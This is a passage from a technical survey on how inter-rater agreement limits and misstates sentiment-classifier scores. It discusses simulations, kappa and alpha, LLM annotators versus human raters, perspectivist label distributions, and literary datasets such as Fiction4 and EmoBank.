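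Boguslav and Cohen also argue that the 20 results are not noise, because the systems' F1 rises with the raters' agreement, with a Spearman correlation of 0.81. This is weak evidence, because they selected systems whose F1 was above the agreement figure, and that selection alone would produce a positive correlation. F1 can't exceed 1, so a selected system must score between 0.95 and 1 if raters agree at 0.95, but it can score anything above 0.2 if they agree at 0.2.

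Two of their cases are more convincing. The lie-detection system beat both the raters' raw agreement and their kappa, but this was not hard because people are only slightly better than chance at detecting lies. In a 2015 competition on finding events and times in clinical notes, a few systems matched the adjudicator's labels more closely than the two raters did. That is a demanding test because an adjudicator usually starts from the raters' own labels.

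### Simulated raters and a simulated model

Richie and colleagues avoided mismatched measures by simulating the raters and the model and scoring both in the same way. In their first experiment, each text is a number drawn from a bell curve centered on zero. The probability that a rater labels it positive rises with the number, from 27% at −1 to 50% at 0 and 73% at 1. Two raters each label half of 1,000 training texts, and both label the same 100 test texts. The model is a logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a positive label for each number and outputs the more likely label.

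Over 100 runs, the model's average F1 against the raters was 0.67, while the raters' F1 against each other was 0.58. Measured by kappa, the model scored 0.35 and the raters 0.16. The model scores higher because it always gives the more likely label, and the raters often don't. Its kappa is also below the theoretical maximum. When two labels are equally common, the highest possible kappa against one rater is the square root of the raters' kappa, here 0.40.

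The two raters follow the same rule, so the experiment could equally describe one person labeling the test texts twice. A model can therefore also score above a person's agreement with their own earlier labels.

Across the 100 runs, the model's F1 tended to be higher when the raters agreed more (a correlation of 0.48), even though the raters' rule never changed. In runs where the raters happened to choose the more likely label more often, they matched both the model and each other better. Richie and colleagues suspect that this link between agreement and model scores helps explain why people believe in the ceiling.

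The second experiment made the simulation more realistic. One rater was now more likely than the other to call a text positive, as can happen with sentiment. Richie and colleagues varied how consistent the raters were, whether their labels depended partly on a second number that the model wasn't given, and whether the model chose its labels at random in proportion to its estimated probabilities. They ran each of 54 combinations of these settings 400 times, and the model's average F1 was higher than the raters' in 46 of the combinations.

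Differences between the raters' thresholds widened the model's lead. A model trained on labels from both raters learns a threshold between theirs, so it is closer to each rater than they are to each other. Something similar may have happened with the German tweets, where two raters who often disagreed supplied more than 90% of the labels. Even when the raters were more consistent, the model scored higher in most settings. In the combination of settings that Richie and colleagues consider realistic, the model outscored the raters even though it lacked some of their information. The raters in that case had a kappa of 0.61 and slightly different thresholds.

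The raters beat the model eight times, always when it lacked information that they had. In seven of these cases, the model also chose its labels at random. A model that always gave the more likely label lost only once, when the raters were most consistent, had identical thresholds and relied most heavily on the number the model lacked.

These settings favor the model because the hidden number has at most half the weight of the visible one, which gives the model access to at least 80% of the variance in what the raters base their labels on. A word-counting classifier applied to sarcastic tweets probably has access to much less.

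The valence formulas give a more general condition for when raters still win. If a model's scores have a correlation of c with the true valence, their correlation with one rater is c × √r, while the raters' correlation with each other is r. The model therefore beats the raters only if

c > √r

The condition is the same when the model and one rater are both scored against the average of the other raters. The model's correlation with the true valence must be above 0.63 when r is 0.4, and above 0.89 when r is 0.8. So a model can most easily beat raters on texts where they agree least, and a high score relative to human agreement may only mean that the raters were inconsistent.

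### Language models against several raters

Researchers now often compare language models with human raters because they want to use the models to label data. Some of these comparisons favor the model. In *Cross-Cultural Transfer of Emoji Semantics and Sentiment in Financial Social Media*, Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) used GPT-5 to label the sentiment of tweets about stocks and cryptocurrencies, and had people check 2,700 tweets in English, Spanish, Japanese and Turkish. GPT-5's agreement with the majority label of three raters was 0.80, while agreement between pairs of raters was 0.67 to 0.71.

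But a majority label contains less error than one person's label, so it is easier to match. Suppose there are two equally common labels, all tweets are equally ambiguous, and pairs of raters agree at 0.69. A fourth person would match the majority of the other three at about 0.75 if the 0.69 is a raw percentage, and at about 0.80 if it is corrected for chance. By this estimate, GPT-5 did about as well as one more human rater, or slightly better. *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from chatbots, includes a similar warning about its comparison of language models with the average of two experts' scores.

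Other researchers set the ceiling too low. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024) estimates an "upper bound" by drawing one person's rating at random for each item and correlating these ratings with the average of everyone's. With five raters and an average correlation of 0.4 between raters, this method gives about 0.72, although a perfect model would reach 0.88. The study attributes scores above its bound to estimation error, but a good enough model can exceed this bound, just as it can exceed the human baseline.

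Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, designed a fairer comparison. They leave out one rater at a time and score both that rater and the model against the remaining raters. The measure is the share of remaining raters who chose the same label or, for numerical scores, the square root of the average squared distance from the remaining raters' scores. The "average advantage probability" is how often the model does at least as well as the left-out rater, averaged over all raters.

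On the five invented sentences from the earlier sections, the example model does at least as well as rater 1 on four, rater 2 on three and rater 3 on four, so its average advantage probability is 0.73. Raters 1 and 2 each do at least as well as the model on four sentences, and rater 3 does so on two. The model is therefore level with rater 1, worse than rater 2 and better than rater 3.

One odd win for the model is on the sarcastic "Well, that went brilliantly", which it scored 7 and rater 1 scored 2. The other two ratings are 2 and 8, and 7 is closer than 2 to their midpoint of 5. Scoring by squared distance gives an advantage to middling scores on texts that split readers, even if no reader would give such a score.

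Calderon and colleagues tested six language models on ten datasets, and at least one model passed on nine of them. Nearly all the models passed on the sentiment data, which came from CEBaB, a collection of restaurant reviews. The test allows for the lower cost of using a model, so a model slightly worse than the raters can still pass. The best of the six were GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, both from 2024, and newer models would probably do better.

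Researchers can also compare models with individual raters instead of the majority label. *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) did this for sentiment and emotion labels on 40 text fragments. Two raters agreed with each other 70% to 80% of the time, and with the language model at about the same rate. But in that round they were correcting labels the model had already assigned, and Resnik and Lin note that people who review someone else's labels tend to accept them in unclear cases. This probably had a small effect here, because agreement fell only slightly when the raters labeled texts without seeing the model's answers.

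*Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) uses alpha to measure both agreement among human raters and agreement between language models and a senior researcher. The task, finding language that evaluates people or things or expresses feelings, is close to sentiment analysis. For evaluations of things, the human raters reached alphas of 0.20 to 0.25, while the models reached at least 0.30. Qwen and Llama also identified expressions of feeling better than the human raters did. But the senior researcher's labels reflect one person's reading, so the models may have matched that person's habits more than the text's meaning.

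*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) covers more kinds of labeling, with text samples from 14 published papers. It compares language models and paid crowd workers with the same three human coders, pair by pair. The models' average alpha with the coders was 0.329, compared with 0.199 for the crowd workers, and the models were closer to the coders in 11 of the 14 papers. Each sample had only 20 texts, so the results for single papers are rough, but the average gap of 0.129 has a 95% interval of 0.033 to 0.226. These results don't show whether the models match the coders better than the coders match each other.

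In *Comparing large Language models and human annotators in latent content analysis* (2025), Bojić, Zagovora and colleagues found that language models, particularly GPT-4, could replicate human judgments of sentiment and political leaning but were less dependable on emotional intensity. On sarcasm, reliability was low among both the models and the people. Most of the models were still very consistent when they labeled the same texts again later, so a model's consistency over time doesn't show that it has understood the sarcasm.

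## Random and systematic disagreement

Alpha measures how much raters disagree but not how. They may make random mistakes, or they may share a habit, such as choosing neutral whenever a text is hard to read. Random disagreement makes a model look less accurate than it is, while a shared habit can make it look more accurate. Measured accuracy can therefore be too low on one dataset and too high on another with the same alpha.

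Suppose two datasets contain texts with five equally common correct labels, from very negative to very positive. Each text contains a weak clue that points to the correct label 36% of the time and to each of the other four 16% of the time. In the first dataset, each rater gives random labels to 18% of the texts. In the second, each rater picks 20% of the texts at random and labels them neutral regardless of their content. Alpha is 0.67 in both.

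| | Random labels | Overused neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha between raters | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Model's accuracy against a rater's labels | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Model's accuracy against the correct labels | 0.36 | 0.20 |

A model trained on the random errors still learns to follow the clue, because the errors contain no competing pattern. It loses a few points of accuracy where the raters' labels are wrong. In the other dataset, neutral makes up 36% of the labels and is the most likely label even when the clue points to another one (33% against 29%). The model therefore learns to call every text neutral. This makes it useless, but it gets the higher score because the test labels have the same bias toward neutral.

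A stronger clue reverses this result. If the clue is right 60% of the time and points to each of the other labels 10% of the time, the model trained on the overused neutral labels follows the clue again. Its measured accuracy is 0.52 and its real accuracy is 0.60.

### Reidsma and Carletta's simulation

Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, measured both effects on simulated data, where the correct labels are known. They generated 3,000 samples, each with one of five labels and a clue with five possible values, and tested eight levels of how strongly the clue predicted the label. They then added errors to imitate a human rater, in 200 versions ranging from no agreement beyond chance (a kappa of 0) to perfect agreement.

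For each version, they trained a neural network on 2,000 of the samples with errors. They tested it on the other 1,000 twice, once against the labels with errors, which gives the accuracy a researcher would normally measure, and once against the correct labels, which gives the real accuracy.

When the errors were random, measured accuracy was lower than real accuracy, and the gap was wider when the clue was stronger. The network could ignore random errors even at very low values of kappa.

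When the simulated rater overused the least common label, measured accuracy was too high at low values of kappa. With a very strong clue, this happened only below a kappa of about 0.55. With a moderate or strong clue, it happened at kappas between 0.67 and 0.8, a range researchers commonly tolerate. With a weak clue, it could happen even above 0.8. Using alpha instead of kappa or changing the dataset size made little difference.

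Real raters make both random and systematic errors, so the exact turning points matter less than how they change with the strength of the clue. Literary prose has few openly emotional words, so it probably contains weaker clues for a model than product reviews do. An acceptable alpha is therefore less reassuring for a novel than for a set of reviews.

### Looking for patterns in the disputed texts

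Reidsma and Carletta recommend taking only the texts that two raters labeled differently and testing whether one rater's label predicts the other's. If it does, the disagreement contains a pattern that a model could learn. For example, one rater may often label rhetorical questions as yes/no questions while the other labels both kinds correctly.

The check needs an adjustment, especially when there are few possible labels. Two raters always give different labels to a text they dispute, so knowing one label narrows down the other. If the only options are negative and positive, one label completely determines the other. An ordinary test for association would therefore find a pattern even in random errors. The researcher should instead compare the disputed texts with what random errors would produce if the two labels had to differ.

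In the five-label example, random errors spread the disputed texts evenly over the ten possible pairs of labels, so 40% of these texts have neutral as one of their two labels. When the raters overuse neutral, all of the disputed texts do. Comparing how often each rater chose each label would not reveal this overuse, because both raters chose neutral equally often.

Finding no pattern in the disagreements doesn't prove that there is none. The raters may have labeled too few texts in common, as Reidsma and Carletta point out, and when both raters make the same error on a text, it doesn't show up as a disagreement. For complicated cases, Reidsma and Carletta suggest simulating the suspected kind of error to see how much it could distort the score.

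### Raters who disagree with themselves

A pattern in the disagreement may also reflect real differences of opinion. Researchers can distinguish these from inconsistency by asking the same raters to label the same texts again.

In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) measured how often raters agreed with each other and with their own earlier labels on four tasks, including sentiment. For each task, 16 crowd workers labeled 50 texts that earlier raters had disagreed on, then labeled them again two weeks later. The sentiment labels were positive, negative and objective. Two raters chose the same sentiment label 63.6% of the time, and one rater repeated their own label 69.2% of the time. Across all four tasks, the figures were 66.7% and 74.2%.

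If raters had no stable differences of opinion, two people would match each other as often as one person matches their own earlier label. On these texts, then, stable differences account for only about 6 of the 36 percentage points of disagreement, and raters' inconsistency accounts for the rest. The share may differ in other data, because the sample was small and contained only disputed texts.

Abercrombie and colleagues hoped to learn why raters disagree about a text by looking at both how often raters agree with each other and how often they repeat their own labels. If raters disagree with each other but repeat their own labels, the text is probably subjective. If they also contradict themselves, the text is probably ambiguous or difficult, or the raters were careless. The first pattern appeared in 10% of the sentiment texts and the second in 46%.

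A test did not support this interpretation. Two researchers judged whether each text was subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, and their judgments were not significantly related to the agreement rates. But the researchers hardly agreed with each other about the sentiment texts (a kappa of 0.11), so the test could not have confirmed the interpretation even if it was correct.

Self-agreement also depends on how long raters wait before rating the same item again. Abercrombie and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Kiritchenko and Mohammad in which inconsistency grew as the gap increased from minutes to days. Their search of more than 80,000 papers on language processing found only 56 that report self-agreement, and 15 of these don't give enough information to work out the gap.

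A rater's inconsistency can follow a pattern too. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), an expert reader divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labeled each segment's role in the plot, such as contact or disruption. The reader, who had designed the labels, did this three times over periods of weeks to months. Kappa between the reader's labels from different rounds was only 0.17 to 0.29. In two of the myths, the reader assigned much the same sequence of roles each time but began a role one step earlier or later about twice as often as chance would predict.

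That result comes from one reader on a task other than sentiment, and Shvets designed the test after noticing the pattern. If readers of novels do something similar, they may place the same change of mood a sentence earlier or later on a second reading. This would lower their agreement with themselves on individual sentences but hardly change a curve of sentiment across the book.

### The disagreement deconvolution

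Repeat labels can also correct a model's score for inconsistency. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, score models against each rater's primary label, the one the person would choose most often if they labeled the text many times with no memory of earlier answers. Suppose there are two labels and a rater departs from the primary label with probability p. Two answers from that rater differ if exactly one of them is a departure, so

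rate of self-disagreement = 2p(1 − p)

p = (1 − √(1 − 2 × rate of self-disagreement)) ÷ 2

Few raters label the same text twice, so Gordon and colleagues pool the texts that divide raters to a similar degree. They used a set of 1.8 million online comments that raters had marked as toxic or not. On comments that 55% to 60% of raters had marked as toxic, raters contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, which gives a p of 0.176. If six out of ten raters call a comment toxic, the estimated share whose primary label is toxic is

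(0.6 − 0.176) ÷ (1 − 2 × 0.176) = 0.65

The correction moves the split from 60/40 to 65/35. If p is larger than the minority's share, the method treats the majority label as everyone's primary label.

Gordon and colleagues then scored an "oracle", an imaginary model that always outputs the majority label. Its accuracy against majority labels is 100% by definition. The table shows its accuracy against individual raters before and after the correction.

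| Task | Against the original labels | Against estimated primary labels |
|---|---|---|
| Judging the credibility of articles | 49.1% | 62.6% |
| Rating adult content on web pages | 79.1% | 79.5% |
| Naming objects in photographs | 90.1% | 91.1% |
| Choosing the meaning of a word | 98.7% | 99.7% |

Even after the correction, no model could match more than about 63% of raters' credibility judgments. None of the datasets contains sentiment labels, and three of the four in the table had no usable repeat labels except those for adult content. Where usable repeat labels were missing, Gordon and colleagues estimated p from how well similar raters' labels predicted each person's choices.

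Gordon and colleagues' main result for toxic comments is a fall in ROC AUC from 0.95 to 0.73. ROC AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen toxic comment higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The 0.95 is the best published result against majority labels, and the 0.73 is the oracle's result after the correction. They describe the oracle's scores as the highest any classifier could get. This is true for accuracy but not for ROC AUC, because the oracle answers only yes or no. A model that ranked comments by the share of people who would object to them could get a higher ROC AUC.

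The validation used 577 comments that some raters had labeled at least three times, with each person's most frequent answer as the primary label. The correction closed only 27% of the gap between the oracle's accuracy on the uncorrected labels and its accuracy on the primary labels, so much of the inconsistency remained.

### The case against a single gold standard

Some researchers think it is a mistake to expect one correct label. Basile (2020), in *It's the End of the Gold Standard as we Know it*, argues that when a judgment depends on the person making it, raters who disagree can all be right. On this view, known as perspectivism, the desolate and neutral readings of the lamp sentence are both correct, and a majority vote wrongly counts one as an error. Basile asks researchers to give differing opinions equal weight, publish every rater's labels and test models against those labels. *The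 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) replaces the word "disagreement" with "variation", because "disagreement" suggests that two views cannot both be right.

Basile supports the argument with a simulation in which ten raters, in two groups of five, label 1,000 items. One setting controls how often raters make mistakes and another controls how often the groups hold different opinions. The accuracy of a classifier trained on majority labels fell as mistakes became more common, but this relationship weakened as the groups' opinions diverged. Basile then trained and tested a separate classifier for each rater and averaged the ten scores. This average followed the rate of mistakes much more closely.

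The simulation is a hard case for majority voting because its two groups of five raters tie whenever the groups hold different opinions and nobody makes a mistake. It also gives every rater a stable opinion that a classifier can predict from the item. The repeat-labeling results suggest that opinions about sentiment are less stable, at least for disputed texts.

It is also unclear which groups of readers would hold different opinions. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works on rater disagreement, reports that gender, age and similar traits do not consistently explain differences in sentiment labels, though they matter more for judgments of offensive language. Instructions can matter too. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) observes that raters usually get little context and have to make their own assumptions about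 the task. For example, raters can label Mohammad's sentence about refugees by its event or by its tone.

### Scoring against the distribution of labels

Researchers who keep every rater's label can have a model predict what share of raters will choose each sentiment. Suppose ten people label "The lamp in her window was out again", and five choose negative, four neutral and one positive. The table shows the distance between three models' predictions and these shares, where lower is better.

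| | Negative | Neutral | Positive | Top label matches majority? | Manhattan distance | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | – | – | – |
| Model A | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 | yes | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Model B | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | no | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Model C | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.45 | no | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Manhattan distance adds up the differences between the predicted and actual shares. Wasserstein distance also accounts for the order of the labels, by multiplying each misplaced share by the number of steps it has to move. Models A and C both misplace 0.35 of the raters, but A confuses neutral with negative, while C confuses negative with positive, which is two steps away. Model A ranks first on accuracy, and B and C tie. Model B ranks first on both distances, because its predictions are closest to how the raters were divided.

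*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the third Learning with Disagreements shared task, a competition that uses these distances. Fifteen teams predicted the distribution of labels, each rater's label, or both. None of the four datasets is about sentiment, but two are related to it. One contains English replies rated for sarcasm from 1 to 6, and the other social media replies in nine languages labeled as ironic or not.

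| Task (lower is better) | Best system | Always the most frequent answer | Random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm, distribution (Wasserstein distance) | 0.75 | 1.17 | 1.54 |
| Irony, distribution (Manhattan distance) | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| Sarcasm, individual raters (average error as a share of the scale) | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| Irony, individual raters (share of labels wrong) | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.50 |

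One system, Opt-ICL, had the best result in all four rows. It gives a language model as many of a rater's earlier labels as possible, asks it to predict that rater's next label, and combines the predictions for all raters into a distribution. Its developers found that the earlier labels made a large difference and that the raters' demographic details made almost none. So individual raters have habits that a model can learn. Learning these habits helped much less with irony than with sarcasm, and the competition did not test the systems on new raters.

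A few raters give only a rough estimate of how readers in general are divided, which adds to the measured distances. The irony dataset has about five raters per reply. If exactly half of all readers would call a reply ironic, five raters cannot split evenly, and a model that correctly predicted 50/50 would have an average Manhattan distance of 0.375. For a reply that splits readers 90/10, a correct prediction would have an average distance of 0.24. A large part of the best system's 0.42 may therefore be unavoidable.

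### Careless labels and the need for one answer

Keeping every label includes the careless ones, and a model scored against the full distribution of labels scores better for reproducing them. In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) try to remove careless labels without removing minority opinions. Their statistical model assumes that each group of raters has its own correct label for each text, and estimates how often each rater's label differs from their group's correct label.

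Ivey and colleagues trained classifiers on politeness ratings, using either labels cleaned in this way or the full set of individual labels. The classifiers trained on cleaned labels came closer to the distribution of labels from a separate set of raters. Even a majority vote often worked better than keeping every label. On ratings of offensiveness, cleaning the labels made no significant difference. Like the rule Lee and colleagues used to drop outlying ratings, it can also discard a reading that the rest of the group missed.

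Asking raters to check their labels is another way to find mistakes. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), four people judged whether one sentence follows from another and explained their answers, then reviewed their own and each other's explanations. The reviews found many errors among the legitimate differences. But the original rater did not object to 92 of the 153 "neutral" labels that reviewers rejected, so it is hard to say whether these were errors or opinions. A simpler check, which Fleisig and colleagues recommend, is to include some texts that no attentive person could dispute, such as the complaint about the cold soup.

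Users also often need a single answer. In Gordon and colleagues' example, a website must either remove a comment or leave it up. Even if a model predicted exactly how people would divide over the comment, many of them would still disagree with the decision. Gordon and colleagues therefore score the decision by how many people would agree with it. Fleisig and colleagues note that even most perspectivist papers score models against averaged labels, partly because models usually produce one output and there is no established way to judge that output against many opinions.

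The best single answer depends on what the user needs. Model A is better for a user who wants one label for the lamp sentence, because its "negative" agrees with five of the ten raters and model B's "neutral" agrees with four. A scholar who plots sentiment across a novel needs an average. If negative counts as −1, neutral as 0 and positive as 1, the raters' average is −0.40, model A's is −0.75 and model B's is −0.30, so model B is better for the plot.

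## Agreement and model scores on fiction, poetry and other literary text

Researchers have published both rater agreement and model scores for hymns, fairy tales, a Hemingway novel and Sylvia Plath's poems, which is enough to apply the ceiling formulas to literature. By these formulas, a perfect model would reach correlations of 0.87 to 0.93 on these texts, while the best models in the same study reached 0.62 to 0.72. Rater error explains at most about a third of the gap between the best models' scores and 1.

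### Why readers rate the same literary sentence differently

Fiction often conveys a feeling without naming it. *Sentiment Below the Surface* (Feldkamp, Overgaard and colleagues, 2024) connects this to T. S. Eliot's "objective correlative", a set of objects or events that stands for an emotion. In Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*, the old man says "Ay", and the narrator compares the sound to the noise a man might make as a nail goes through his hands into wood. Human raters scored the sentence as negative, but a model trained on Twitter posts scored it as neutral.

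Sentences like this are common. Feldkamp and colleagues collected 3,825 literary sentences that human raters had placed clearly above or below neutral, and the Twitter-trained model gave a near-neutral score to 1,194 of them (31%). Those sentences had more words for concrete things and fewer for strong emotion or sensations inside the body. This shows where the model disagrees with its raters, which is not quite the same as where raters disagree with each other. But raters also have to infer the implied feeling, and some of them miss it too. The raters of *BHAAV* (2019), a collection of sentences from Hindi stories, found implied emotions confusing and marked some of them neutral. They also had trouble with sarcasm, and with sentences whose context didn't show who or what the feeling was about.

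Other sentences contain two feelings at once. Bizzoni and Feldkamp (2024), in *Sentiment Analysis for Literary Texts*, had two people with literature degrees rate all 1,923 sentences of the Hemingway novel, and several of the larger disagreements were over sentences like these. In one, the old man hits a fish on the head "for kindness" and kicks it while it is still shuddering. One rater gave it a 6, perhaps for the old man's intention, and the other gave it a 2, perhaps for the fish's suffering. The sharks cause a similar problem because they are the old man's enemies, yet the narrator calls them beautiful. Raters have to decide whose view of the scene to score, and the valence scale doesn't record that decision.

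Context can also make raters disagree. Both raters read the novel from beginning to end and were told to score the sentiment of each sentence without overthinking the story. Bizzoni and Feldkamp say this was not always easy. The raters scored "They were immune to its poison" as mildly positive, while a Twitter-trained model, which was given only that sentence, scored it as strongly negative.

Raters who read the surrounding text can also agree on a feeling that the sentence alone doesn't convey. The ceiling formula treats anything the raters agree on as predictable, so it overstates the accuracy limit for a model that gets one sentence at a time.

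Giving a model the missing context did little in the one test described here, though it should help. Rebora, Lehmann and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing ChatGPT to Human Raters and Sentiment Analysis Tools*, used four German children's and young adult novels with 22,860 sentences. Twenty readers rated each book, one sentence after another. An early ChatGPT model, GPT-3.5, agreed with these readers less than most of them agreed with each other. For 2,000 of the sentences, the researchers then added one to 16 preceding sentences to the prompt. Agreement hardly changed, except on a book for six- to eight-year-olds, and in 13 cases the model continued the story instead of rating it. Newer models follow such instructions much better, so the result is weak evidence of how much context could help them.

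### Fiction4 and EmoBank

The raters of the Hemingway novel contributed to Fiction4, a collection of 6,300 sentences and lines of verse that Feldkamp and colleagues assembled. It has four parts:

- 2,026 lines from 65 Danish hymns, published between 1798 and 1873, with two raters
- 772 sentences from three of Hans Christian Andersen's fairy tales, with three raters
- the 1,923 sentences of *The Old Man and the Sea* (1952), with two raters
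- 1,579 lines from the 40 poems in Plath's *Ariel* (1965), with three raters

The raters were four researchers, three of them with a background in literary studies, and they scored each line from 0 to 10.

*EmoBank* has about 10,000 English sentences from blogs, letters, newspapers, essays, travel guides, fiction and news headlines. Crowd workers gave each sentence ten valence ratings on a five-point picture scale. Buechel and Hahn removed about 10% of the ratings because a suspicious number of workers had chosen the lowest value for all three qualities rated (valence, intensity and sense of control).

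Alpha is 0.67 for Fiction4 as a whole and 0.34 for EmoBank. The gap doesn't show that literature is easier to rate than blogs and newspapers, because the two groups of raters had different training, scales and instructions. Within EmoBank, where these were the same, fiction has the highest alpha of the six genres that Lyngbaek and colleagues examined, at 0.35, compared with 0.29 for newspapers and 0.23 for travel guides. So fiction was no harder to agree on than news, although a genre with little variation in sentiment will have a low alpha even if its raters are careful.

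Within Fiction4, Feldkamp and colleagues expected the hymns and fairy tales to be simple and Hemingway and Plath to be difficult. Alpha follows that order, from 0.72 for the hymns to 0.58 for the poetry. But the same people did not rate all four parts, and both hymn raters were specialists in 19th-century Scandinavian literature and hymns, so some of the difference may be due to the raters.

Lyngbaek and colleagues suggest in a footnote that an alpha of 0.67 is a good result for literature. They write that people rarely agree more than 80% of the time when they label nonliterary text as positive, neutral or negative, and they equate this with an alpha of 0.80. They cite *Recognizing Contextual Polarity in Phrase-Level Sentiment Analysis* (Wilson, Wiebe and Hoffmann, 2005), a study of short expressions. The two figures aren't equivalent, because alpha corrects for chance agreement and a percentage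 doesn't. If the three labels are equally common, 80% agreement corresponds to an alpha of about 0.70. If 70% of the labels are neutral and the rest are evenly split, it corresponds to about 0.57. An alpha of 0.67 for valence scores on hymns and novels is therefore not clearly worse than 80% agreement on ordinary text.

### Model scores and ceilings by genre

The table puts the published figures next to the ceiling for each set of texts. The model scores are Spearman correlations with the average of the ratings. The Facebook row is for 2,895 status updates with two raters each, whose alpha comes from Lyngbaek, Feldkamp and colleagues (2026), in *Is Sentiment Banana-Shaped?*

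| Text | Ratings per text | Alpha | Spearman between raters | Best model | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hymns | 2 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.915 |
| Fairy tales | 3 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.930 |
| Prose (Hemingway) | 2 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.870 |
| Poetry (Plath) | 3 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.898 |
| EmoBank | 10 | 0.34 | – | 0.67 | 0.915 |
| Facebook posts | 2 | 0.72 | – | 0.78 | 0.915 |

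EmoBank has no Spearman figure because the published data don't identify the raters.

The best model on the fairy tales is MeMo-BERT-SA, built for 19th-century Danish and Norwegian novels. On Facebook it is the Twitter-trained model that Feldkamp and colleagues used. In the other rows it is Sentiment Projection, which uses a neural network to turn each sentence into an embedding, a long list of numbers. Lyngbaek and colleagues, who designed it, separately averaged the embeddings of 204 positive and 168 negative sentences from Fiction4, then drew a line from the negative average to the positive one. A new sentence's score is the position of its embedding along that line.

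Building a model from Fiction4 sentences and then testing it on Fiction4 might inflate its score. Lyngbaek and colleagues say they kept the 372 sentences used to build the model out of the test set, but the sentence counts beside their results add up to the whole collection. Their 2026 study makes this less of a concern, because lines derived from EmoBank and from Facebook posts scored 0.65 and 0.64 on Fiction4, close to the 0.66 for the line derived from Fiction4 itself.

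The ceilings are approximate. Feldkamp and colleagues report slightly different alphas for the same ratings, including 0.64 for the prose, which would raise its ceiling from 0.87 to 0.88. A bigger uncertainty is that the true ceiling on Spearman correlation may be lower where most sentences are neutral. Bizzoni and Feldkamp's results for the Hemingway novel are consistent with this. The average of their three best tools had a Pearson correlation of 0.70 with the raters' mean but a Spearman correlation of 0.61. The two raters' Pearson correlation of 0.65 implies a Pearson ceiling of 0.89, so the tools had plenty of room to improve by that measure too.

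A model's scores on different texts can be compared directly when the ceilings are equal. The Facebook raters agreed with each other much more closely than the EmoBank raters, but EmoBank's ten ratings offset this, and both ceilings are about 0.915. The Twitter-trained model scored 0.78 on Facebook and 0.65 on EmoBank, a gap that rater error can't explain. It probably did better on Facebook because the posts resemble the tweets it learned from. Sentiment Projection, which was built from literary sentences, scored about the same on both collections (0.66 and 0.67).

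Travel guides are a similar case. They have the lowest alpha in EmoBank, but with ten ratings their ceiling is 0.87, compared with 0.915 for letters. The best model score drops much more, from 0.69 on letters to 0.52 on travel guides. Feldkamp and colleagues suggest that travel writing, like fiction, evokes feeling through concrete description, which models tend to miss.

Each of the German novels had 20 readers, so the ceilings are high even if the readers agreed very little. At a single-rater reliability of only 0.2, the ceiling would be a correlation of 0.91. The best tool that Rebora and colleagues tested, a language model fine-tuned on the readers' own ratings, explained 31% to 39% of the variance in the average rating, depending on the book, which is equivalent to correlations of about 0.56 to 0.62. Most of the shortfall must come from the tools or from context they didn't have.

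### Comparing a model with one rater

Lyngbaek and colleagues write that Sentiment Projection "meets or exceeds" the correlation between raters in every genre. Their own table contradicts this for hymns, where the model scored 0.69 and the raters 0.73, and for fairy tales, where it scored 0.66 and the raters 0.68. (Their text gives 0.77 for the hymn raters, which would make the gap larger.)

The comparison also favors the model, because the model is compared with an average of two or three raters and each rater with only one other person. The valence formulas can make the scores comparable. Dividing the model's score by the ceiling estimates the model's correlation with the true valence, and multiplying that by the square root of alpha estimates its correlation with a single rater.

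| Text | Two raters with each other (alpha) | Best model with one rater | Best model with the true valence | Number of raters whose average does as well as the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hymns | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Fairy tales | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.7 |
| Prose | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.7 |
| Poetry | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 1.1 |
| EmoBank | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.73 | 2.2 |
| Facebook posts | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 1.0 |

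The best model does worse than an additional human rater would on the hymns, fairy tales and prose, and about as well on the poetry and Facebook posts.

The model clearly beats a rater only on EmoBank, where it scores 0.67 and the human baseline, one rater against the average of the other nine, is about 0.53. The baseline is low because the crowd workers agree with each other at only 0.34. The model's estimated correlation with the true valence is 0.73, nearly the same as on the Hemingway prose, where it loses to the raters. Its score on EmoBank is still 0.25 below the ceiling.

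The table also shows that alpha can be a poor predictor of model scores. EmoBank's alpha is about half of Fiction4's, but the best overall model scores are 0.67 on EmoBank and 0.66 on Fiction4. Within Fiction4, Sentiment Projection scored highest on the poetry, where the raters agreed least.

Bizzoni and Feldkamp noticed that nearly every model correlated better with the average of their two Hemingway raters than with either rater. They take this as a sign that sentiment behaves almost like an objective measure, with individual errors that cancel out in the average. The arithmetic would produce the same pattern anyway. If two raters' scores are equally spread out and have a correlation of r with each other, then

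correlation with the average = mean correlation with the two raters × √(2 ÷ (1 + r))

The two raters' scores correlate at r = 0.652, so a model's correlation with their average is about 10% higher than its mean correlation with each rater. The combination of the three best tools correlated at 0.66 and 0.61 with the two raters, so the formula predicts a correlation of 0.70 with their average, which matches the measured value. This increase would be the same if the raters had made no errors and simply held different opinions.

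### Readers' feelings and writers' feelings in EmoBank

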